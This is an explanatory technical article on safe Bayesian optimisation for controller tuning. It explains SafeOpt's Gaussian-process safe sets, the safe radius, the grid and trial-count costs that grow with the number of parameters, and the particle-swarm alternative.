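# Safe Bayesian optimisation in high dimensions: why safety-constrained search degrades as parameters are added

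## How does safe Bayesian optimisation work?

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a machine or process by trial and error when some settings would do damage. A statistical model, fitted to the trials so far, predicts how well each untested setting will do and how wrong that prediction could be. The search tries only settings that the model certifies as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists controller tuning, deep brain stimulation and robot learning among the uses of these methods. They work with a handful of adjustable parameters but degrade as more are added, because of what the safety guarantee covers and how far it extends from a tested setting.

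### A controller with two gains

For example, a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, might have to fly one metre sideways and stop. A simple position controller multiplies the distance from the target by one number and the velocity by another, then uses the sum as the desired tilt. Control engineers call these multipliers gains. The first sets how aggressively the aircraft corrects an error, and the second sets how much it damps its motion. Badly chosen gains make the aircraft unstable, and it crashes.

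A controller's adjustable numbers, such as these gains, are its *policy parameters*. The number of parameters is the dimension $d$, here 2. A setting is one choice of values for all of them, represented by a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space. To score a setting, someone has to load it, fly the manoeuvre and compute a number from the recorded flight. The setting's true score is $f(x)$. Nobody has a formula for $f$, and each measurement of it is noisy, takes time and wears the hardware.

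Bayesian optimisation suits this kind of problem because it needs few trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) notes that a classical controller typically has fewer than ten free parameters, while a neural-network controller has thousands or millions of weights. Tens of experiments may be enough to tune the classical controller, according to the paper. Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic model to the scores so far and picks the next trial where the model predicts a very good result or is uncertain enough that one is possible.

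Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is dangerous because it chooses some trials for the information they provide, and informative trials tend to lie far from the starting controller. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, worked out that a standard rule would have started by setting both of their quadrotor's gains to 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the aircraft unstable. Methods that climb the gradient in small steps usually avoid this problem, but they need gradient estimates, which are hard to get from noisy flights, and they can stop at a local optimum.

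### Safe search and constrained search

In *safe* Bayesian optimisation, every trial has to satisfy the constraints, with high probability over the whole run. The similarly named *constrained* Bayesian optimisation requires this only of the final answer, so the search may break the constraints on the way, and usually does. A common method scores each candidate by its expected improvement times the probability that it satisfies the constraints, so a risky setting can still score highest if its expected improvement is large enough. Stenger and colleagues cite an application of this method to a computer-controlled milling machine.

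Some methods fall in between and allow a fixed number of failures. If a fall wastes a run but doesn't break the robot, Fiedler and colleagues recommend a method that learns from crashes over one that avoids them entirely, because a few crashes allow bolder exploration and lead to a better final controller. A constrained method that copes with many parameters hasn't necessarily solved the safe problem, because it was allowed to find the boundary by crossing it.

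### The model

The standard model is a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability distribution over functions. It treats the scores at any finite collection of settings as jointly Gaussian, and so gives a mean and an uncertainty at every setting, tested or not. The *kernel* $k(x,x')$ states how strongly the scores at two settings vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

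where $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the *length scale*, the distance over which correlation fades. Two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length scales it is 0.14, and at three about 0.01, at which point a trial at one setting carries almost no information about the other.

After $n$ trials with measured scores $y_n$, and with a prior mean of zero, the model's mean and variance at a setting $x$ are

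$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x).$$

Here $K_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, $k_n(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each tested setting, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The formulas give the *posterior* mean and variance, which are the model's predictions after taking the data into account. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements. The variance starts at its prior value and drops near tested settings. The variance formula contains no measured scores, so for a fixed kernel the model's uncertainty depends only on where the trials were.

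A *confidence bound* is the mean plus or minus $\beta$ standard deviations,

$$l_n(x) = \mu_n(x) - \beta\sigma_n(x), \qquad u_n(x) = \mu_n(x) + \beta\sigma_n(x),$$

and $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. (Several of the original papers write the multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta}$, which matters when comparing their formulas.)

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, software usually re-estimates the length scale and variances from the data during the search. A safe search can't do this so freely, because an estimated length scale that is too long makes the bounds too narrow and the certificates false. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore set these quantities before the first flight and kept them fixed. The length scale is then an assumption about the machine, and the engineer has to choose one short enough for the assumption to hold.

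### One round of SafeOpt

The standard algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. In its first version, a setting $x$ is safe if its performance $f(x)$ is at least some threshold $h$. The engineer supplies the threshold, the kernel and a *safe seed* $S_0$, which is one or more settings already known to be safe. Without the seed, the engineer could not justify any first trial. The seed can perform badly, so a gentle, sluggish controller from a simulation will do.

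Each round then goes as follows.

1. Update the GP with the latest measurement and recompute the interval from $l_n(x)$ to $u_n(x)$ at every setting. The original algorithm keeps only the overlap between the new interval and all earlier ones, so the bounds never loosen and a setting once certified stays certified.
2. Compute the *safe set* $S_n$, the settings whose safety follows from the lower bounds.
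3. Find the potential maximisers: safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Every other safe setting is already out of the running for the optimum.
4. Find the *expanders*: safe settings where a result as good as the upper bound would certify at least one setting that is still outside the safe set.
5. Among the maximisers and expanders together, test the setting with the widest interval $u_n(x) - l_n(x)$.

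The search can stop once the widest of these intervals is narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. It then returns the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

Enlarging the safe set in step 4 can help find a better controller. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions over a unit square, divided into a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 different safe seeds for each function and 100 trials per run. On average, SafeOpt had lower *regret*, the gap between the best achievable performance and the performance obtained. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because reaching a better region required testing mediocre settings just above the threshold, and it chose settings with higher upper bounds instead.

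### Two ways to certify an untested setting

Step 2 leaves open how a measurement at one setting can establish that a different one is safe. Sui and colleagues used the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the greatest rate at which the function can change with distance. If a setting $x$ has lower bound $l_n(x)$, then at a distance $\|x-x'\|$ the score can have dropped by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, so $x'$ is safe whenever

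$$l_n(x) - L\|x-x'\| \ge h.$$

The alternative is to certify $x'$ as safe when the model's lower bound at $x'$ is at least the threshold, $l_n(x') \ge h$. Sui and colleagues noted that this test can be combined with the Lipschitz test or used alone. Roboticists mostly dropped the Lipschitz test. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constant is another number that can be wrong, and that the kernel already encodes an assumption about smoothness. The search barely moves if the constant is too large and tests unsafe settings if it is too small. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a bound on the rate of change has a clear physical meaning, and that an algorithm should use it when it is known.

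Without $L$, the expander test must also change. Berkenkamp and colleagues add an artificial data point to the model, as if a trial at $x$ had returned $u_n(x)$, and count how many new settings the updated lower bound would certify as safe. If the count is above zero, $x$ is an expander.

### How far one trial reaches

As a simple example of the GP test, let the prior mean be 0, the prior variance 1, the safety threshold 0 and $\beta = 2$. Before any trial, the lower bound is $0 - 2 \times 1 = -2$ everywhere, so no point passes the test, and the first trial is justified only by the safe seed $x_0$. Suppose a noiseless trial at $x_0$ returns a score of 1.

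Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $x_0$ and some other setting $x$. With a single noiseless observation the formulas shrink to

$$\mu(x) = \rho, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \rho^2.$$

The setting $x$ is safe if $\rho - 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \ge 0$. Since $\rho$ is positive, one can square both sides, which gives $\rho^2 \ge 4(1-\rho^2)$, or

$$\rho^2 \ge 0.8.$$

For the squared exponential kernel $\rho^2 = \exp(-r^2/\ell^2)$, where $r$ is the distance from $x_0$. The condition becomes $r^2 \le \ell^2 \ln 1.25$, so

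$$r \le 0.47\,\ell.$$

This distance is the *safe radius*. A trial that came out one prior standard deviation above the threshold certifies settings up to a little under half a length scale away. If the search space is a unit cube, with every parameter running from 0 to 1, and the length scale is 0.2, the safe radius for such a trial is about 0.094. The radius doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for two gains as for twenty.

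In the same example, the mean at the edge of the safe set is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the interval runs from 0 to 1.79. Every safe setting is still a potential maximiser, because its upper bound is at least 1, the score already obtained. SafeOpt next tests a setting on the edge, because the interval is widest there and a good result would certify more settings as safe. If that trial returns the predicted 0.89, the safe set extends to about 0.99 length scales from $x_0$ in that direction, so expansion proceeds in steps of roughly half a length scale.

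The general formula, for a measurement that lies $y$ prior standard deviations above a threshold at the prior mean, is

$$r = \ell\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{y^2}{\beta^2}\right)}.$$

The radius is zero when $y = 0$, which is why Berkenkamp and colleagues warn against setting the threshold equal to the initial controller's performance. No point around the seed could then be certified as safe, so the search would never leave it. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 cuts the radius from 0.47 to 0.32 length scales. Keeping $\beta$ at 2 but switching to the rougher Matérn kernel that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the quadrotor (smoothness parameter 3/2) also gives 0.32. Small amounts of noise matter less, and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the radius from 0.47 to 0.46.

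The Lipschitz test gives a similar distance here. Under this model, the function's slope along any one direction has a standard deviation of $1/\ell$, which is 5 for a length scale of 0.2. A Lipschitz constant of 10, or two standard deviations, would certify everything within $1/10 = 0.1$ of the seed. But the constant has to bound the slope across the whole space, and the steepest slope there is probably steeper than 10.

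### Several constraints

A single performance threshold is often not enough to keep a robot safe. A controller with high gains can track its target closely on average and still overshoot into a wall or exceed the motors' limits. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore extended SafeOpt to handle a performance function $f$ and $q$ separate safety functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, where a setting $x$ is safe if $g_i(x) \ge 0$ for every $i$. A safety function can be any quantity computed from the recorded trial, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle along the flight path.

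Formally they treat all $q+1$ functions as one function with an extra input, the index of the function, so that a single GP covers them and the kernel can express correlations between, say, performance and overshoot. Each trial yields $q+1$ measurements. The round of SafeOpt keeps its shape, with three changes:

- The safe set is the intersection of the sets that the individual constraints allow.
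- The maximisers depend on $f$ alone, the expanders on the safety functions alone.
- The next trial is the maximiser or expander with the widest interval on any of the functions. If the functions have very different scales, the user has to rescale them first, or the one with the largest units decides every trial.

Because the certified region is the intersection of the regions certified for each constraint, the tightest constraint limits its size. Suppose a trial clears one constraint by one prior standard deviation and another by half of one, with the same length scale for both and the other assumptions unchanged from the worked example. The first constraint alone would allow a radius of 0.47 length scales around the trial, but the second allows only 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25 length scales.

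For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a simplified version that uses only the GP's lower bounds to certify settings as safe. They proved that it stays safe under the same assumptions about the confidence bounds, but could not easily prove that it explores everything it safely could.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

A safe search can't guarantee finding the best setting overall. If a strip of unsafe settings separates two safe regions and the seed lies in one of them, the search may never reach the other, even if its settings are much better. Sui and colleagues therefore define the target as the *safely reachable optimum*, the best setting in a set that is built outward from the seed. If $f$ were known on the current set up to an error $\epsilon$, each step would add every setting $x$ for which some $x'$ in the set satisfies $f(x') - \epsilon - L\|x-x'\| \ge h$, until the set stopped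 growing. In their experiments the unsafe comparison method ended with negative regret, because they measured regret against this optimum and the unsafe method could find better settings outside the reachable set.

The SafeOpt theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a user-chosen $\delta$, that every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and that, after a finite number of trials, the setting it returns is within $\epsilon$ of the safely reachable optimum. Safety follows almost directly from the confidence bounds. If the true function lies inside its confidence interval at every setting and every trial, any setting whose certified lower bound meets the safety threshold is safe. The argument for optimality is that repeated testing shrinks the widest interval among maximisers and expanders until either the safe set grows or there is nothing left to learn about the reachable settings.

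SafeOpt needs its confidence bounds to hold for all settings and all rounds at once. Two standard deviations give 95 per cent confidence only for one setting in one round, so SafeOpt needs a larger $\beta$, which the theory computes from $\delta$, the noise level and two further quantities. One is the *maximum information gain* $\gamma_T$, the most one can learn about the unknown function from $T$ trials. The other is the function's *RKHS norm*, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that one can build from weighted sums of kernel bumps.) A single bump of height 1 under a kernel with prior variance 1 has norm 1, and a function that swings steeply within a fraction of a length scale has a large norm.

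So the guarantee rests on several things that the engineer has to supply correctly:

- a seed that really is safe;
- noise of a known, bounded or at least light-tailed size;
- a Lipschitz constant, if the algorithm uses one;
- a kernel whose function space contains the true function;
- a number $B$ that is at least as large as the function's RKHS norm.

The last requirement, a known bound on the RKHS norm, is the hardest to defend. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) lists it as a requirement of SafeOpt and its extensions, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls it a severe limitation. An engineer may have a feel for how fast a tracking error can change with a gain, but hardly anyone has one for an RKHS norm. The bound affects the algorithm as well as the proof, because a valid $\beta$ depends on the bound and the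 safe set depends on $\beta$. Most implementations avoid the problem by fixing $\beta$ at a small constant such as 2 or 3, so the algorithm still runs but the theorem no longer applies.

Sui and colleagues also assume that the set of possible settings is finite, as do Berkenkamp and colleagues in their analysis. Gains are continuous, so someone has to lay a grid over them before the first trial. Steps 1 to 4 of each round then work through the points of that grid.

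## Why does computing the safe set become infeasible?

A grid with $n$ points per axis has $n^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. At 10 points per axis, two parameters give 100 settings, four give 10,000 and six give a million. Ten parameters give ten billion, and storing only a lower and upper bound for each setting takes 160 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. SafeOpt also has to recheck the whole grid after each trial, because a new measurement can change the model's predictions anywhere.

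The expander test takes even more computation. In the worst case it compares every safe point with every point outside the safe set, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of grid points. If half the grid is safe, four parameters need 5,000 × 5,000, or $2.5 \times 10^7$, comparisons, and six parameters need $2.5 \times 10^{11}$. At a billion comparisons a second, the test takes 0.025 seconds for four parameters, about four minutes for six and 29 days for eight, and the computer has to repeat it before each trial.

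Those times assume the Lipschitz test, where a comparison needs little more than the distance between two points. The GP version has to recompute the lower bounds outside the set for each safe setting, so each comparison takes roughly as many multiplications as there have been trials. After 100 trials, the six-parameter search would take about seven hours to choose the next trial.

A well-written program can avoid much of this. SafeOpt only needs the expander with the widest interval, so the program can check the safe settings from widest interval to narrowest and stop at the first one that would certify a new setting as safe. But it still has to compute the bounds at all $n^d$ points before it can sort them.

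When Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two parameters of their quadrotor's controller, each trial took well under a second of computation on an ordinary laptop. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same method can take several minutes per trial with four parameters.

### Why a coarser grid fails

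Using fewer points per axis limits the size of the grid, but it can space the points too widely for the safe set to grow. Suppose the computer can handle about a million points. With five parameters, that allows 16 points per axis, spaced 0.067 apart in a unit cube. With six, it allows 10, spaced 0.111 apart. In the worked example, where the length scale was 0.2, the safe radius around the seed was 0.094. The seed's nearest neighbours are inside that radius with five parameters but outside it with six, so with six the model can't certify any of them and the safe set never grows.

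This failure is easy to miss. SafeOpt tests the seed, finds no expander and no other candidate for the best setting, and returns the seed. The theorem still holds, because the seed is the only safely reachable setting on that grid and therefore the best reachable one. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the original controller was already optimal.

A seed with a larger safety margin has a larger safe radius, but the required margin soon becomes unrealistic as parameters are added. The table shows how far above the safety threshold a noiseless first trial must score to certify its nearest neighbour on a grid of about a million points. It uses the same kernel, length scale of 0.2 and $\beta = 2$ as the worked example.

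| Parameters | Points per axis | Spacing | Margin needed (prior standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.067 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.111 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.167 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.333 | 7.8 |

Under the model, a given setting has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring two or more standard deviations above the threshold, and practically no chance of scoring 7.8 or more above it.

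Scattering the million points at random instead of on a grid soon stops helping as parameters are added. On average, 3.7 points would fall within the seed's safe radius with six parameters, 0.3 with seven, and 0.03 with eight.

So the grid has to be fine enough for the safe radius, which here means at least 12 points per axis. That is 3 million points for six parameters and 62 billion for ten. Real problems can need a finer grid than this example. Berkenkamp and colleagues let each of two quadrotor gains vary over a range of 0.7 and set the length scale to 0.05. With their rougher kernel, a noiseless trial one prior standard deviation above the threshold would have a safe radius of about 0.016, which requires 46 points per axis. Two gains need only about 2,100 points at that spacing, but four would need 4.5 million.

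Duivenvoorden and colleagues rule out a coarse grid for the same reason: settings have to lie close together before the model can extend safety from one to another. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* describes a choice between exponentially growing time and memory and rapidly growing gaps between points, which can in the worst case leave the safe set empty. This seems to have happened in one of the paper's experiments. The researchers trained controllers for several simulated robots, changed the simulation so that the controllers were no longer optimal, and then used SafeOpt to learn a correction to each motor command. A running robot needed six corrections and a four-legged one needed eight. In both cases SafeOpt barely explored, even with an RKHS norm bound so small that it caused frequent safety violations on other tasks. Excessive caution is therefore unlikely to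 be the cause, and the paper attributes the result to the coarse grid. The experiment used a length scale of 0.1 on a unit cube. With the same kernel, $\beta = 2$ and a margin of one prior standard deviation, a fine enough grid would have needed about 1.3 billion points for the six-parameter robot.

Researchers put the practical limit in different places. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, consider SafeOpt difficult to apply above three dimensions. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* calls gridding prohibitive "even in moderate dimensions". Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, say that current safe exploration methods are inefficient in large, high-dimensional spaces and may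 become infeasible. These are judgements from experience. The limit depends on the length scales and on how long the operator will wait between trials, so no single number fits every machine.

### Costs that don't come from the grid

The work of fitting the Gaussian process depends mainly on the number of measurements and little on the number of parameters. Fitting requires solving a system of equations with one row per measurement, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. A hundred trials that each measure performance and two safety functions give 300 rows, or some 27 million operations, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The number of parameters affects only the calculation of distances between settings, where the work grows in direct proportion to it. Once the program has fitted the model, it needs about $300^2$, or 90,000, operations to compute the bounds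 at one new setting. Most of the computation comes from repeating this at every point of the grid.

Choosing the next trial is a separate difficulty that also affects ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A program scores candidate settings with an *acquisition function*, such as the upper confidence bound, and looks for the highest score. This function usually has many local peaks, so finding the highest is a non-convex optimisation problem over all $d$ parameters. Kirschner and colleagues point out that most of the literature treats this computation as negligible compared with running a trial, but that in practice it makes the method intractable in high dimensions. They address this by searching along one line at a time.

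A poor answer to this search problem doesn't endanger the machine, because safety only requires certifying the setting about to be tested. If the search returns the second-best peak, the program can still check the lower bound there with one prediction before running the trial. Grid-free methods rely on this to search for one good point inside the safe set instead of listing the whole set.

### Particle-swarm SafeOpt

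Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced the grid with *particle swarm optimisation*, which moves a population of candidate settings, called particles, through the parameter space. At every step, each particle keeps some of its velocity and adds a random pull towards the best safe point it has visited and another towards the best point any particle has found. The search runs on a computer and queries only the GP, so the quadrotor flies once per round, after the swarms have finished.

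The method uses separate swarms because expanders and maximisers lie in different places. Both swarms look for high values of

$$I(x)\,\bigl[\sigma_n(x) + p(l_n(x))\bigr],$$

where $p$ is zero for a safe setting and becomes more negative the further the lower bound falls below the threshold, here set to zero. The particles therefore seek uncertain settings but pay a penalty for leaving the safe set. The factor $I$ differs between the two swarms:

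$$I_{\text{exp}}(x) = \exp\bigl(-5\,l_n(x)^2\bigr), \qquad I_{\text{max}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(l_{\max} - u_n(x)\bigr)}.$$

The program measures all bounds in prior standard deviations. $I_{\text{exp}}$ is 1 on the edge of the safe set, where the lower bound equals the threshold, and falls to 0.29 where the lower bound is half a standard deviation above the threshold. This draws the expander swarm to the edge. $I_{\text{max}}$ gives higher scores to settings whose upper bound exceeds $l_{\max}$, the highest lower bound in the safe set. A third swarm searches for $l_{\max}$, and the setting where it finds this bound is the current best guess at the optimum. When the swarms stop, the program tests the best expander or the best maximiser, whichever is more uncertain.

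The particles need safe starting points, so the program keeps a sparse list of settings it has already found to be safe. After each round it adds any safe particle that lies far enough from everything on the list. It measures distance in units of the step over which the kernel's correlation falls to about 0.95, which is a fifth of a length scale for the kernel in these experiments. The same unit sets the particles' initial speed, so that they move away from known settings without leaving the safe set.

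The documentation of the SafeOpt software package describes this version as a heuristic for larger dimensions, with a default of 20 particles per swarm. Three swarms therefore need 60 predictions per step, regardless of how many parameters the controller has.

Duivenvoorden and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor flying a circle three metres across. Its adaptive controller estimates disturbances during flight and compensates for them. They first tuned two parameters of the horizontal controller: a filter's cutoff frequency and a number that sets the desired speed of response. The cost fell by 83.5 per cent. The search found the best setting on the 43rd flight and met its stopping rule after 187. Choosing each setting took between 0.22 and 0.53 seconds.

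For the second experiment, the researchers added the same two parameters for the vertical controller and a height change of half a metre. Choosing a setting now took between 0.32 and 0.46 seconds, so doubling the number of parameters made almost no difference to the computing time. The value of the cost function fell by 49.7 per cent over 100 flights, after which they stopped the search, although it had not converged. The improvement came from better altitude tracking, while horizontal tracking became slightly worse.

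These results support the claim about computing time well, but they are weaker evidence for safe tuning in four dimensions. Because an ordinary kernel would have needed too many flights, the four-parameter search used an additive one, which assumes that the vertical parameters affect the cost independently of the horizontal ones. The two-parameter search also broke its safety constraint several times, although the quadrotor never crashed. Duivenvoorden and colleagues attribute these violations to the long length scales they had chosen to speed up exploration. The swarm search worked correctly, but the model had wrongly classified those settings as safe.

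Later work on industrial motion systems continued to use swarm search. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) combined it with GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) and ran the combination on a real rotational drive. GoOSE is a relative of SafeOpt that expands the safe set only where this could help certify a promising setting as safe. According to *Safe risk-averse Bayesian optimization for controller tuning* (2023), the efficient swarm search made GoOSE usable for such machines.

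### Searching from many starting points

Most current Bayesian optimisation software maximises the acquisition function by local search from random starting points and keeps the best result, rather than using a grid or a swarm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* applies this approach to a safe method by restricting the search to certified settings, and reports excellent performance on synthetic and benchmark functions.

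The swarms start from settings already known to be safe, which avoids starting outside the safe set. In the worked example with six parameters, only about one random point in 270,000 falls within the safe radius of the seed, so a program that picked starting points from the whole cube would nearly always begin outside the safe set. Duivenvoorden and colleagues describe a related problem with an earlier safe method by Schreiter and colleagues (2015), which searched with a general-purpose algorithm called DIRECT and wasted significant time on unsafe settings.

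This approach can also leave out expanders and choose the safe setting with the highest upper bound. That removes SafeOpt's most computationally intensive step, but Sui and colleagues found that a search using this rule can get stuck.

### What is lost with the grid

On a grid, SafeOpt checks every safe setting for its ability to enlarge the safe set. If it finds no expander, none exists on that grid. The expander swarm doesn't check this. It searches for uncertain settings near the edge of the safe set, and testing one may not enlarge the set, for instance because the setting lies against the boundary of the search space. The swarm may also miss a narrow passage into a better region. If it returns nothing useful, the program can't determine whether the safe set has stopped growing or the particles searched in the wrong places. The trials are still safe as long as the confidence bounds hold,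 but the method no longer guarantees reaching the safely reachable optimum. The original proof doesn't apply to a continuous space either, because its limit on the number of trials grows with the number of grid points in the reachable set and becomes infinite as the grid is refined.

Replacing the grid with a swarm speeds up the search for the next setting but doesn't reduce the number of trials, because the safe radius is unchanged and each flight certifies no more of the space than before. Duivenvoorden and colleagues say their method solves the computational problem but not the statistical one, because the number of trials needed for convergence with a standard kernel still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their two-parameter search took 187 flights to converge. If two more parameters multiplied that number by another 187, the four-parameter search would take about 35,000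 flights, or 24 days of continuous flying at a minute each. They suggest building known structure into the kernel, accepting a looser stopping rule or lengthening the length scales, though they blame the last of these for the constraint violations in their two-parameter search.

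## How many safe trials does expansion take?

Even with unlimited computing power, a safe search has to run its trials on a real machine. An ordinary optimiser can test any setting next, but a safe search can reach a distant setting only through a chain of trials, each providing data the model needs to certify the next setting as safe. Once a setting is certified, the engineer can load it directly, whatever setting the machine ran last.

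### Covering the space

In the worked example, a trial that scores one prior standard deviation above the threshold certifies a ball of radius 0.094 in a unit cube. Certifying the whole cube therefore takes at least as many trials as the cube's volume divided by the ball's,

$$N \ge \frac{1}{V_d\, r^d},$$

where $r$ is the safe radius and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. With two parameters the ball is a disc of area 0.028, so the search needs at least 36 trials. With five parameters it needs 25,000, and with ten it needs 7 billion. At one minute per flight, that is 17 days of flying for five parameters and about 13,000 years for ten.

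| Parameters | Trials to cover the cube (at least) | Steps from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 8 |
| 3 | 280 | 10 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 17 |
| 20 | $10^{22}$ | 24 |
| 100 | $10^{142}$ | 53 |

The covering calculation is an illustration, not a theorem. It treats each trial separately, but in a Gaussian process nearby trials together certify a larger region than they would separately. For example, two noiseless trials that each score 1 certify the point midway between them even if it lies 0.9 length scales from both, which is nearly twice the safe radius of either trial alone. Doubling the radius divides the count by $2^d$, but that still leaves about 7 million trials with ten parameters. Covering only the safe settings also lowers the count, but they make up half the cube on average in this example, so the reduction is small. Other simplifications make the count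 too low, since the balls have to overlap to leave no gaps and a trial that scores less than 1 certifies a smaller ball.

Following a known direction takes far fewer trials than covering the space, because the number of trials grows with the square root of the number of parameters rather than exponentially. The distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is $\sqrt{d}/2$. If every trial keeps the same margin and certifies another 0.094, the search reaches the corner in 8 steps with two parameters, 17 with ten and 53 with a hundred. Smaller margins require more steps but don't change this growth rate. With ten parameters, the search takes 33 steps if each trial clears the threshold by only half a prior standard deviation.

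The search has to find the direction first, though. Estimating the slope along every axis takes about $d$ extra trials per step, which brings the total to about 190 trials for ten parameters and 5,400 for a hundred. The whole route also has to be safe. Along a straight line, a function drawn from the example's model crosses the threshold about once every three length scales on average. With ten parameters, the straight path from centre to corner is eight length scales long, so it would probably pass through unsafe settings and the search would need a detour.

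### The reachable safe set

Sometimes there is no detour, and expansion stops before it has covered every safe setting. The limit is the *reachable safe set*, $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, which Sui and colleagues build outward from the seed $S_0$ to define the safely reachable optimum. Settings outside it may be safe, but no method can certify them if it estimates $f$ only to within $\epsilon$ and extends safety only through the Lipschitz constant.

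A safe search can't enter a safe region that a strip of unsafe settings separates from the seed. A setting at distance $a$ from the strip can score at most $La$ above the threshold, because otherwise the function could not fall below the threshold by the strip. The ball that the setting certifies therefore has a radius of at most $a$ and can't extend into the strip. This holds however thin the strip is. Crossing it requires some other protection, such as the backup controller that a later method, GoSafeOpt, switches to when a trial goes wrong.

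The error $\epsilon$ can also close off a region. If two regions are connected only by a narrow corridor where every setting scores less than $\epsilon$ above the threshold, the search can't cross from one to the other.

Extra parameters can help here. Two regions that are separate when an engineer tunes two gains may be connected when a third can also vary, because the search may be able to go around the strip along the new axis. It still has to find that route in a larger space.

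### SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials

The SafeOpt theorem includes a limit on how many trials the search needs. In the notation used here, where $\beta$ multiplies the standard deviation, Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt has found a setting within $\epsilon$ of the best in $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ by trial $T^*$, the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{T^*}{\beta_{T^*}^2\,\gamma_{T^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\bigl(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\bigr)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2})}.$$

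The terms have the following meanings:

- $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of grid points in the reachable safe set, calculated as if measurements were perfect. If the reachable share of the grid stays the same, this number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.
- $\epsilon$ is the accuracy the engineer asks for. Because it appears squared, halving it requires at least four times as many trials.
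- $C$ accounts for measurement noise. With a prior variance of 1, it is 1.7 for a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 11.5 for a standard deviation of 1.
- $\beta_{T^*}$ and the maximum information gain $\gamma_{T^*}$ both grow with the number of trials and depend on the number of parameters.

The bound on the number of trials depends on the size of the reachable set because the proof divides the search into stages, each ending when the safe set grows. In the worst case, the safe set grows by only one grid point per stage, so there can be as many stages as reachable points. The proof allows each stage enough trials to shrink the widest interval below $\epsilon$.

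The bound is far larger than the trial counts seen in practice. Sui and colleagues ran their synthetic tests on a grid of 2,500 settings. Suppose half of these are reachable, the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and the required accuracy is 0.1. Even with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 10$, both well below what the theorem would require, the bound is almost nine million trials, while the tests used 100 per run. The theorem gives a number of trials that is always enough, so it doesn't prove that any particular search needs that many.

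The bound gets worse if the search also certifies settings with the GP's lower bounds, as most robotics applications do. Sui and colleagues then have to replace $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ with the number of points in the whole grid, safe or not. The GP test can certify points that the Lipschitz test can never reach, so the reachable set no longer limits the number of stages.

More recent work removed the set-size factor altogether. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, studied robots that explore a space with unknown obstacles. They test any certified point whose interval is at least $\epsilon$ wide, and stop when there are none left. If $w_i$ is the width of the interval at the $i$-th test point just before the trial, then after $n$ trials

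$$n\,\epsilon^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 \le C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because every width is at least $\epsilon$. The right-hand one holds because each trial at an uncertain point yields information, and $\gamma_n$ limits the total. The count doesn't restart when the safe set grows, because the search keeps all earlier data. With the same $\beta$, $\gamma$, noise and accuracy as before, the bound gives about 6,900 trials instead of nine million, and it holds for continuous spaces as well as grids.

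So the number of grid points in SafeOpt's bound comes from the method of proof and does not measure how many trials safety requires. The number of parameters still affects the newer bound, but only through $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

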